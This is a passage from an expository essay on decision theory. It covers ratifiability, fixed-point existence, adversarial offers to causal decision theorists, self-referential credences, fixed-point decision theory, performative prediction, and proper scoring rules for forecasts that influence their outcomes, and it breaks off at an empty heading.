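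4. If $P_\sigma$ varies continuously with $\sigma$, best responses survive in the limit. Suppose some strategies approach $\sigma$, and their best responses approach $\tau$. Then $\tau$ is a best response to $P_\sigma$. If another act were strictly better than $\tau$ there, it would already have been strictly better shortly before the limit.

Kakutani's theorem states that under these conditions some $\sigma$ belongs to $BR(\sigma)$.

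With two cities, this can be seen by plotting the man's best response against $q$. When $q$ is below 0.45, Death is probably in Damascus and the best response is to go for certain, so the graph is at height 1. Above 0.45, the best response is to stay, so the graph is at height 0. At exactly 0.45, every mixture is a best response, so a vertical line connects the two levels. The diagonal, where the best response equals $q$, has to cross the graph somewhere, and does so on this vertical line.

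If the man cannot randomize, the only possible probabilities are 0 and 1. The function sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so it has no fixed point. The same is true of the function for the agent guessing a bit against the reversing predictor.

The argument also fails if Death's response is discontinuous. Suppose he goes to whichever city the man is more likely to choose, and tosses a fair coin if the two are equally likely. The man should then go when $q$ is below one half and stay when it is above. He should also stay when $q$ is exactly one half, because staying is worth 0.5 and going only 0.4. No value of $q$ is therefore a best response to itself.

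There is a fixed point again if Death's response is steep but continuous. If Death's probability of going to Aleppo rises linearly from 0 at $q = 0.495$ to 1 at $q = 0.505$, it is 0.45 at $q = 0.4995$, and that strategy is ratifiable. As the response gets steeper, the ratifiable $q$ approaches one half, which is also the game-theoretic solution against an opponent who just wants to be in the same city as the man.

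Arntzenius gives a similar proof that equilibrium credences exist, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem covers functions that return a single point, which is enough here because his agents revise their credences gradually instead of jumping to a best response. He sets aside discontinuous predictors, arguing that the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, so no physical system could implement one. That may be true, but it helps little in practice, because against the steep version of Death the man would have to control his own probabilities to within a fraction of a percentage point.

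### The best strategy may not be ratifiable

The man's ratifiable strategy isn't the best one by the policy-dependent formula. If he goes with probability $q$, and Death does too, the value of the whole strategy is

$$V(q) = (1-q)\,q + q\,(0.9 - q) = 1.9q - 2q^2$$

This is highest at $q = 0.475$, where it is 0.45125, compared with 0.45 for the ratifiable strategy. Raising $q$ from 0.45 to 0.475 increases the probability that the man and Death end up in different cities from 0.495 to 0.49875. He gains 0.00375 from that and loses 0.0025 to higher expected travel costs.

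But the better strategy is unstable. If Death goes to Aleppo with probability 0.475, staying is worth 0.475 and going only 0.425, so the man would rather stay for certain. A strategy fails the ratifiability test if he could do better by switching while Death's probability stays the same, so the test leaves out the benefit of changing that probability.

The loss is tiny here, but it can be very large. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, insisting on a ratifiable choice costs the agent \$999,000. A problem may also have several ratifiable choices of unequal value. When a correct guess of 1 pays 10 in the copying predictor problem, guessing 0 is still ratifiable but earns only 1. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent is in an equilibrium to which no other is superior. This condition selects guessing 1, but it doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is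 the only ratifiable choice.

### What keeps the agent to the mixture?

At $q = 0.45$, staying and going are each worth 0.45, and so is every mixture of them. The man therefore has no reason to use the chance device rather than simply go to Aleppo. But if he is disposed to do that, and Death can foresee it, Death will be in Aleppo too. The equilibrium depends on how the man breaks the tie, which his expected utilities do not determine.

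Joyce accepts this and concludes that either city is permissible. He compares a hasty chooser to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card, although looking is free. Causal decision theory, as he understands it, tells agents to act only on credences that reflect all such free evidence, including their own current inclinations. Once the man has taken this evidence into account, he is indifferent. The mixture is ratifiable, but Joyce thinks this gives no reason to prefer it, because its expected utility is no higher than that of the alternatives.

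Joyce also denies that foreseeable regret makes a choice irrational. He discusses Anil Gupta's example of someone with a strong urge to smoke who may have a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. People inclined to choose cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, and vice versa, but both groups would be much worse off with nothing. People inclined to abstain do best by abstaining. Abstaining is the only ratifiable act, but it would be a terrible choice for someone who is almost sure to be in one of the other groups. Arntzenius could answer that being undecided between the cigar and the cigarette is also an equilibrium, and a better one.

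Joyce would reply that the man need not listen to his future self, because he doesn't yet fully trust that self. After leaving for Aleppo, the man will be confident that Death is there, but he now gives this a probability of only 0.45, so his later regret may well be unwarranted. This reply is hard to accept if Death is reliable. The man's later belief rests on everything he knows now plus one true fact, his destination, and he has no reason to think that learning it will mislead him.

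A further problem arises if the mixture is only a state of indecision. Suppose Death foresees which city the man will end up in, and not merely the man's 0.45 credence that he will go to Aleppo. The man still values each city at 0.45, because he is 55% sure that Death will be in Damascus and 45% sure that Death will be in Aleppo. But he is also certain that he and Death will be in the same city, so his own credences imply that he will die, for an average payoff of −0.045. The value of 0.45 was right when Death made a separate draw, but being undecided doesn't guarantee one. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many unstable cases, although he tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

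A real coin makes the draws separate only if Death cannot foresee how it will land. In a version by Paul Weirich that Armendt describes, Death knows if the man randomises, and if he does, Death abandons his appointment book and finds the man wherever he is. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that people can often go back on a coin toss after seeing the result. Armendt thinks it is restrictive for a decision problem to forbid or penalise coins, but he also warns against claiming to solve a problem by giving the agent options it didn't have.

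### The adversarial offer

The man in Damascus is in trouble whatever theory he follows, but the buyer in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) can avoid a loss by buying nothing. A seller offers two boxes for \$1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put \$3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he cannot base his choice on a coin toss that she is unable to predict.

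Whichever box he buys contains money with probability 0.25, so he pays \$1 for something worth \$0.75 on average, an expected loss of \$0.25. Buying neither box is the best choice under both evidential decision theory and the policy-dependent formula.

Causal decision theory tells him to buy. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. His choice cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he uses these same numbers to evaluate every option. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, which gives it a probability of $1 - p_1$, and the probability for box 2 is $1 - p_2$. Since the three credences add up to 1,

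$$(1 - p_1) + (1 - p_2) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

At least one box must therefore have a probability of one half or more of containing \$3, so buying it looks worth at least $\tfrac12 \times 3 - 1 = 0.5$ dollars. This holds whatever the buyer believes about his own choice. If he suspects that he will buy box 1, box 2 looks attractive, and if he thinks he will buy neither, both boxes look attractive.

None of his three options is ratifiable either. If we assume that the seller, when mistaken, is equally likely to predict either of the two wrong options, the expected profits in dollars are as follows.

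| Decision he takes for granted | Buying box 1 | Buying box 2 | Buying neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 0 |
| Buy box 2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy neither | 1.625 | 1.625 | 0 |

A ratifiable option would have the highest number in its own row. The policy-dependent formula instead compares the diagonal numbers, −0.25, −0.25 and 0, so it selects buying neither.

Lewis defended two-boxers by arguing that they never had a chance at the million. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer in their example could have kept his money but chose to lose some of it. A causal theorist may reply that walking away is also a mistake, because the buyer probably leaves behind two boxes with \$3 in each. But any seller who can predict causal theorists has a reason to make them this offer, whereas people have little reason to set up Newcomb's problem for them.

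The loss can also be certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for \$0.20. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects to lose \$0.25 on it. Since he can't make Tuesday's choice yet, he treats it like any other event and pays the \$0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. This is a *Dutch book*, a series of deals that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss.

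### Replies to the offer

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal theorist might raise that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ about which box he buys, she can profit by putting any amount between \$2 and $2/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ dollars in the other box. With 55% accuracy, she could put in \$2.10, and the buyer would lose 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost against people, over about 2.2 million rounds. They also consider a buyer that is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. She can predict what such a program will do, and it would be strange to conclude that it therefore cannot follow causal decision theory.

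If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, he can toss it to choose between the boxes. Half the time he gets the one with \$3, for an average profit of \$0.50. This is the only ratifiable strategy, so a theory that requires ratifiability would have him toss the coin. Causal decision theory on its own doesn't require the toss. It allows the toss only when the boxes seem equally good, and even then it also allows him to pick the box that comes first alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

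The seller can also leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. If he assumes he will toss the coin, he would rather not buy, and if he assumes he won't buy, he would rather buy either box. No strategy is then ratifiable. This doesn't contradict the existence argument, because the seller's response changes abruptly as soon as his choice is no longer certain.

Suppose instead that the seller can see whether the buyer tosses a coin, and empties the boxes if he does. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so causal decision theory advises against it. The buyer goes back to choosing a box outright and losing \$0.25. A ratificationist could insist that rational agents can always randomise in secret, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that Newcomb's problem is possible.

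Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks that causal decision theory should evaluate an option by the agent's credences at the moment of choice. On this view, neither buying a box nor walking away is ever rational, and the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer will resolve his indecision, he makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the \$0.20. If she can foresee it, the problem has no equilibrium, and Schwarz can understand someone who says that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. His own intuition, though, is that buying nothing is better than buying a box.

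*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) claims that, in a similarly unstable variant of Newcomb's problem, someone who actually reasoned causally would end up randomising in their head. Forbidding randomisation would then amount to forbidding causal decision theory. The paper leaves open whether this also applies to the adversarial offer. Even if it applies to people there, it wouldn't apply to the deterministic program.

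Joyce's requirement to deliberate fully doesn't prevent the loss. Because the problem is symmetric, the buyer's deliberation can settle at a credence of one half that he will buy each box. Under the assumption about mistakes in the table, each box then has a probability of 0.5625 of containing money and seems worth about \$0.69 more than it costs, so he may buy either. But if the seller still predicts his purchase with 75% accuracy, he loses \$0.25 on average, and he could have worked this out from his own credences.

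The certain loss is easier to avoid. On Tuesday the buyer could follow the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday, which rules out paying the \$0.20 because refusing both offers is better. This doesn't help with the original offer, where he has only one decision to make. It also has strange consequences. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the plan he would have committed himself to before his first decision, he should take one box, but if he had no decision to make about the peppermint, his first decision would come after the scan and he should take both.

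Causal theorists can defend such a reversal in Newcomb's problem, because the agent loses his influence over the box when the scan happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that their case involves no comparable loss of influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction.

Another proposal is that the buyer could replace his single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set, including one under which box 1 is probably empty and one under which box 2 is probably empty. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, both boxes look like bad purchases and he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets him \$1,000 more under every distribution.

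## Beliefs that change what they are about

Death and the seller respond to what someone is going to do, but the speaker stumbles because she is sure she will. If she had been sure she would get through the speech, she might have. Either belief could turn out to be accurate, but she has to adopt one before the facts can support it.

A sentence about the agent's own credence can be worse. Let X be the sentence "Annie's credence in X is below one half". If her credence is 0.3, X is true, and she should have been certain of it. If she becomes certain, X is false, and her credence should have been 0. At exactly one half, X is also false. So if Annie's credence is $p$, the accurate credence would be

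$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{if } p \ge \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

No $p$ satisfies $f(p) = p$, so no credence is accurate. The agent facing the reversing predictor could at least toss a coin, but tossing one wouldn't help Annie, because X depends on whatever credence she ends up with.

The sentence comes from the philosopher Michael Caie. *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani, 2014) explains that it differs from the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") because it can be true or false without contradiction. Anyone except Annie can be certain of X and be right, such as a friend who knows that her credence is 0.3.

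### Can incoherent credences be rational?

Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, which require Annie's credences in X and not-X to add up to 1. One popular argument for coherence is based on accuracy. In this argument, a credence's inaccuracy is its squared distance from the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one), and the inaccuracy of a pair of credences in X and not-X is the sum of the two. For any incoherent pair, some coherent pair is less inaccurate whether X is true or false.

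In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie argued that this reasoning breaks down for sentences like X. The following figures show why.

| Credence in X | Credence in not-X | Inaccuracy if X is true | Inaccuracy if X is false | Actual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The credences in the first row are incoherent, and those in the second are better in both middle columns. But if Annie moved from the first row to the second, X would become true and her inaccuracy would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. She would be making the same mistake as the student who decided not to study. The third row shows the most accurate coherent credences Annie can have, and they are twice as inaccurate as those in the first.

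Incoherence usually has a practical cost too. With the credences in the first row, Annie would pay \$1.50 for two bets that together always return \$1. But here she can lose money even if her credences are coherent. A bookmaker who knows her credence in X can sell her a bet on X if that credence is one half or more, and buy one from her if it is lower, and she loses either way.

Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) raised a related problem, which Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017) sets out in full. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten will come out with probability $1 - 0.5x$. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten will come out with probability one half, and the best she can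 do is have a credence of one half that each will. Her expected inaccuracy is then $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, her inaccuracy about that child is 1, but all ten come out and she can be certain that they will. By this measure, the false belief gives a lower expected inaccuracy whenever the summerhouse holds more than four children.

Greaves concluded that a theory on which credences aim at overall accuracy would have Emily deny what she plainly sees. Konek and Levinstein reply that she can evaluate the act of coming to have certain credences separately from the credences themselves. The act is good if it changes the world in the way she wants, while the credences are good if they fit the world as it is. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a detective follows a shopper and writes down what he buys.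 If the shopper has "butter" on his list but picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then records the margarine as "butter", the mistake is in her record, and she can't correct it by swapping the goods.

On this view, taking the bribe may be the best act for someone who only wants accuracy, but the resulting credences are irrational. Emily would know that a different set of credences, which assigns probability 1 to the presence of all eleven children, describes the world better than her own. James Joyce has defended the accuracy programme similarly, arguing that credences are estimates, not options to choose for their effects.

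This seems right about Emily, who has an obviously accurate belief available about the child in front of her. Konek and Levinstein think their treatment extends to Caie's cases, but it helps Annie much less. If her credence in X is 0.5 and she knows it, she can see that X is false and that 0 would be more accurate. If her credence is 0, she can see that X is true and that 1 would be more accurate. Every credence she could have, coherent or not, fails the test, so she is in the same position as the man in Damascus before anyone offers him a chance device.

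Mahtani suggests asking only whether *someone* could have the same credences and be well calibrated, meaning that the credences match how often such claims are true. The friend could, so Annie's credences can be rational even though they would never be calibrated if she held them. Caie replies that this is the best way to save the requirement of coherence, but he doesn't see why anyone should care whether credences could be calibrated unless calibration is a goal. If it is, Annie should presumably get as close to it as she can, and sometimes the closest credences are incoherent.

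Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, think that philosophers in this debate have treated two separate projects as one. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, instead recommends that Annie suspend judgment about X. She would then avoid assigning X a probability that is bound to be wrong, but she would still need a way to decide whether to accept a bet on X.

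### Choosing among beliefs that would be accurate

Unlike Annie, the speaker has more than one belief that would be accurate if she adopted it. Abram Demski's forum post *FixDT* describes a decision theory for such cases, *fixed-point decision theory*, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. His example is the railway platform in *Harry Potter* that you can reach only if you believe you can walk through the wall. An agent that starts with an ordinary probability distribution either happens to believe this already or never gets through.

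The agent in FixDT therefore starts with a function $f$ from probability distributions to probability distributions. Given a distribution $p$ that the agent might adopt, $f(p)$ is what it thinks the probabilities would then be. An ordinary prior is the special case where $f$ returns the same distribution for every $p$. The agent must satisfy two constraints:

1. *Epistemic constraint:* it settles on a distribution with $f(p) = p$, so that its beliefs don't refute themselves.
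2. *Instrumental constraint:* among those distributions, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

At the wall, certainty of getting through and certainty of hitting the bricks are both fixed points, and the agent picks the first because it wants to catch the train. In the copying predictor example, where a correct 1 earned a reward of 10, the same rule selects "the bit is 1". FixDT combines two of the standards for a choice, a true model and a good outcome, by choosing the model with the best outcome from those that would be true if the agent believed them.

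Annie can't meet the epistemic constraint, because $f$ has no fixed point. Demski avoids this problem by requiring $f$ to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point, as it did for the man in Damascus. Suppose Annie's $f$ instead falls steeply from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, with a fixed point at 0.5. If her credence really is 0.5, X is false, so she meets the constraint only by being slightly wrong about how X depends on her credence. Demski justifies the continuity requirement on the grounds that $f$ represents the agent's own view and that continuity reflects a limit to its self-knowledge. That is reasonable if Annie can't tell a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501, but less so if she can.

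FixDT also doesn't need a separate category for actions. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will. The belief that the motor will turn on is then self-fulfilling, and the robot moves by choosing to believe it. Demski liked this idea but became pessimistic about it because the robot would have to learn which parts of the world respond to its beliefs.

### Which fixed points can an agent learn?

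Suppose an agent controls a heater in this way. If its credence that the heater will be on is $p$, the heater comes on with probability

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 0.25 \\ 2p - 0.5 & \text{if } 0.25 < p < 0.75 \\ 1 & \text{if } p \ge 0.75 \end{cases}$$

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Those at 0 and 1 are *attracting*. An agent with a credence of 0.9 finds that the heater always comes on, so if it keeps adjusting its credence to what it sees, it will move to 1. The fixed point at 0.5 is *repelling*, because the slope of $f$ in the middle is 2 and each adjustment there doubles the distance from 0.5. If the agent's credence is 0.51, the heater comes on 52% of the time. If it adjusts to 0.52, the frequency becomes 54%, and further adjustments raise it to 58%, 66%, 82% and finally 100%. An agent that starts at 0.49 ends up at 0 in the same number of steps.

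Suppose the room is comfortable only if the heater runs half the time. FixDT would choose 0.5 if the agent knew $f$, but the agent has to learn it. It starts with several hypotheses about $f$ and uses a weighted average of them. It observes only whether the heater came on, not the probability, so it gives more weight to hypotheses that were pulling its credence towards what happened. At a credence of 0.51, a hypothesis that pulls back towards 0.5 loses weight on average, because the heater comes on more often than the agent expects. So experience counts against settling at 0.5, even though a credence of exactly 0.5 would be accurate. Near an attracting fixed point, hypotheses that pull towards it gain weight instead.

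Attracting fixed points can also remain unknown. Suppose the agent wants the heater on all the time, and its only alternative to $f$ is the false hypothesis $g(p) = p/2$, which pulls every credence halfway to 0. If it gives the two equal weight, it uses

$$h(p) = \tfrac12 f(p) + \tfrac14 p$$

At $p = 1$ this returns 0.75, so being certain that the heater will be on is no longer a fixed point. The only remaining fixed point is 0. The agent settles there and the heater stays off, as both $f$ and $g$ predicted. Neither hypothesis gains or loses weight, and the agent can stay there forever without learning that the heater would have worked.

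This happens only if $g$ has a weight of more than 0.4. With a weight of 0.2, the average has fixed points at 0, about 0.57 and about 0.89. The agent picks 0.89, the heater comes on every time, and $g$ loses weight because its predicted probability was only 0.44. A false hypothesis escapes refutation only if the agent initially trusts it enough to avoid the situations that would refute it. Demski compares this to a weakness of decision markets, in which a trader can bet heavily against an option and get the money back when nobody chooses it.

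Demski presents these arguments as reasons for pessimism, not as a proof. A reviewer of the post is more optimistic about attracting fixed points. The reviewer imagines an agent watching two devices without knowing which one follows the agent's beliefs and which behaves like a fair coin. If one device keeps doing what the agent predicted and the other produces each outcome about equally often, it becomes far more likely that the agent controls the first, and the agent can then choose what that device does. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with choosing only among attracting fixed points. That may be acceptable for motors, which an engineer can design to respond this way. Elsewhere, Demski points out, the attracting fixed points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. The reviewer's example also contains no hypothesis like $g$, so it doesn't show how an agent would escape from one.

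An engineer could make the good outcomes attracting by having the motor shift the agent's probabilities towards success before acting on them. But the more the motor shifts them, the more of the decision it makes. Demski observes that the motor might as well choose the best action given the agent's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory.

### Public forecasts

Forecasters often face Annie's or the speaker's problem, because people read their forecasts and react to them. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be correct if people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast. The correct forecast is a fixed point, meaning that the outcome matches it after people have reacted.

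Simon wrote about election polls. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and for every point above 50 that a pollster predicts, half a point of her support switches to the underdog. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55% and the forecast is wrong. If he publishes $p$, her share is $0.6 - 0.5(p - 0.5)$, which equals $p$ at about 56.7%. Publishing that number makes the forecast correct, although he would have predicted 60% in private.

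Machine learning has the same problem when people respond to a program's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call such predictions *performative*. Let $\theta$ stand for the program's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data once people respond to them, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on a data point $z$. Settings are *performatively stable* or *performatively optimal* if

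$$\text{Stable:}\quad \theta_S \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

$$\text{Optimal:}\quad \theta_O \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Stable settings are the best ones for the data they produce, so they correspond to a ratifiable choice. Optimal settings are the ones the policy-dependent formula selects.

The simplest way to look for stable settings is to retrain the program on the latest data, over and over. This converges to a unique stable point if

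$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the settings change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. Retraining works if people don't react too strongly to changes in the settings.

The stable point can still be a bad outcome. Suppose a firm can make any quantity $\theta$ from 0 to 1 of a product that is more useful the more people have it. Buyers will pay $0.8\theta$ per unit, and production costs $\tfrac12\theta^2$. If the firm takes the current price as given, its best quantity equals the price. Starting from a quantity of 1, it sees a price of 0.8 and cuts production to 0.8. The price then falls to 0.64 and the firm cuts again, with production approaching zero. The condition holds throughout, since $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1.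 But the firm's actual profit is $0.8\theta^2 - 0.5\theta^2 = 0.3\theta^2$, so making nothing gives the lowest possible profit, while staying at 1 would have earned 0.3.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the loss from settling at a stable point can be arbitrarily large, even when the stable point is unique. In its example, as in the firm's case, retraining leads to the worst settings when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable points are close to optimal under further conditions, but their guarantee is weak when the loss is steep compared with its curvature.

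Stability remains popular because it is easier to achieve. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that whoever deploys the program usually wants the optimal settings, but that stable ones are easier to verify and finding them mostly just takes retraining. To find the optimum, the firm would have to learn how the price responds to its own output, which it can't do while it treats the price as given.

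### Paying for an honest forecast

If the aim is an accurate forecast, stability is the better standard. A *scoring rule* gives an expert a score based on the probabilities he reports and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if an expert who can't influence the outcome maximizes his expected score only by reporting the probabilities he believes. For example, the quadratic rule gives a score of $2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$ when outcome $i$ occurs, where $p_i$ is the probability he reported for it.

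These rules stop working when the report influences the event. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.7 if the expert reports 0.7, and each percentage point he reports above that raises the real probability by 0.3 points. Reporting 0.7 is honest and scores 0.58 on average. But if he reports 0.85, the real probability rises to 0.745 and he scores about 0.60. His report is now off by more than ten points, and he has made the bank more likely to fail. His score improves because an event closer to certain is easier to score well on.

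Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the problem for any smooth response. Their interest was in AI systems that only make forecasts, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals. They proved that, if the response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the reported and the real probabilities averaged 0.10 over 948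 random cases.

With two outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on the expert's influence can design a rule that makes the error as small as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with this guarantee makes the stakes extremely uneven. In their example, the principal pays a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, and for small amounts of influence the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence.

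Honesty also leaves open which honest forecast the expert will give. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes a probability $p$ of a bank run and the real probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both earn 0.82, so the score gives the expert no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank safe. Under FixDT, he would choose 0.1 as long as he cares about the bank.

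Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training a forecaster to fit the outcomes of its last forecast, without rewarding it for having influenced them. A forecast that this training no longer changes is performatively stable, and under a strictly proper scoring rule that makes it a fixed point. They think such a system could be safer because it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve any goal. But the fixed point it reaches can still depend on where training happens to start. In the bank example, 0.6 is a repelling fixed point, so a forecaster that starts at 0.55 ends up at 0.1 and one that starts at 0.65 ends up at 0.9. The starting forecast therefore determines whether depositors lose their savings.

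Another approach is to ask for forecasts that publication doesn't make false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts conditional on other facts. If a forecast affects the bank only through the number of people who withdraw their money, the expert can report the probability of failure for each number of withdrawals, and publishing those probabilities won't change them. But he can still influence how many people withdraw. If he is paid only for the accuracy of his forecast for the number that occurs, he does best by steering depositors towards a number that makes the bank's fate easy to predict, such as all of them withdrawing.

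## Being told that one's own plan will fail

Election forecasts and warnings about banks go out to many people, but a forecast can also be given to one person about what that person is about to do. Suppose your friend's car breaks down next to a junkyard on the way to an important event. She has time to try one repair with spare parts, or she can pay a mechanic who will certainly get the car running. She is far too confident in her diagnosis, so you tell her, "You won't be able to fix the engine." If she trusts you, she pays the mechanic.

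Being told that one's own plan will fail is the main example in Dennis's chapter on *self-referential claims*, which are claims about how the listener's own strategy will turn out. They interest him because plain facts about the world are often a poor substitute for them. If you explain why your friend's plan for fixing an engine won't work, she will think of another plan, and you will have to refute that one too. It would be false to tell her that nobody could fix the engine with these parts. The warning that she won't make money on the stock market is similar, because some traders do make money consistently and you know only that she won't be one of them.

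An agent that maximises expected utility has no obvious way to use this information. It uses its beliefs about engines to work out how likely each repair is to succeed. Dennis wants it also to be able to reason in the other direction, from the fact that a repair won't work to the conclusion that something in its model must be wrong. His intended users are designers of AI systems, who may know that a system will fail at a task without being able to explain why.

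### How a claim about a plan becomes evidence about the world

Your friend's plans have no connection to whatever is wrong with the engine. But once she accepts that her repair will fail, she can infer something about the engine from her plan. If she was going to drain water from the fuel, then water in the fuel isn't the problem.

The success of the repair is a *collider*, a variable that two or more others affect. Two causes that are independent in general can be correlated among cases with the same effect. For example, knowing that a torch's bulb works doesn't normally help you predict whether its battery is flat. But if the torch doesn't light and the bulb works, the battery is probably flat.

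Dennis shows the same effect in the bit-guessing game. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the agent's strategy, and a correct guess scores 1. Someone then tells the agent that "the world is one of the worst for your policy". If the agent always guesses the same value, it can infer that the bit has the other value. If it tosses a fair coin, both values are equally bad, so it learns nothing about the bit. The agent now has to treat an ordinary bit as though the reversing predictor had set it, although nobody has predicted anything.

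Disagreements between evidential and causal decision theorists usually concern cases with a predictor, a twin or a gene, where something influences both the agent's choice and the world. Dennis concludes that the two camps can also disagree about a broken engine, because advice about the agent's own success is enough to link the choice to the world.

### Two readings of the same advice

The advice is about the plan your friend will have after taking it into account, not the plan she had before. That leaves open what she should believe about strategies she considers but doesn't adopt.

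Let $F$ be the claim and $P(w)$ the agent's prior probability for each world $w$, which doesn't depend on its strategy. On the *agent-referential* reading, $F$ would hold of whatever strategy the agent adopted, so each strategy $\sigma$ gets its own posterior:

$$P_\sigma(w) = P(w \mid F \text{ holds of } \sigma)$$

On the *strategy-referential* reading, $F$ is only about the strategy $\sigma^*$ that the agent actually adopts. The agent evaluates every alternative with the same posterior:

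$$P^*(w) = P(w \mid F \text{ holds of } \sigma^*), \qquad \text{where } \sigma^* \text{ is a best response to } P^*$$

Under the agent-referential reading, the agent therefore has a policy-dependent model. Under the strategy-referential reading, it looks for a ratifiable strategy. This second reading is circular, because the agent needs the posterior to find its strategy but can't find the posterior without already knowing that strategy.

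The two readings can recommend different acts. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and another player each cooperate or defect, and the agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Someone tells the agent, "Your opponent will play the same strategy as you." On the agent-referential reading, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates. On the strategy-referential reading, the opponent's strategy stays the same whatever the agent considers doing. Defecting is then better by 1 whichever move the opponent makes, so the agent defects and expects the opponent to defect too.

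Both agents believe the two players will match. They disagree only about what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so the game's outcome can't show which of them read the claim correctly.

Dennis gives an example for each reading. If the opponent is an exact copy of the agent running the same program, it is reasonable to think that the copy would have switched too. But if the opponent's move is a word on a chalkboard, chosen long ago by a coin toss, and only happens to match the agent's, the agent has no reason to think the word would have been different. Dennis warns against concluding that the agent-referential reading is right whenever the two moves have a common cause. He cites a case from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock that has the same causal structure as the twin case but in which, Dennis thinks, that reading would be wrong. He doesn't try to settle which reading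 is correct in general.

### The engine in numbers

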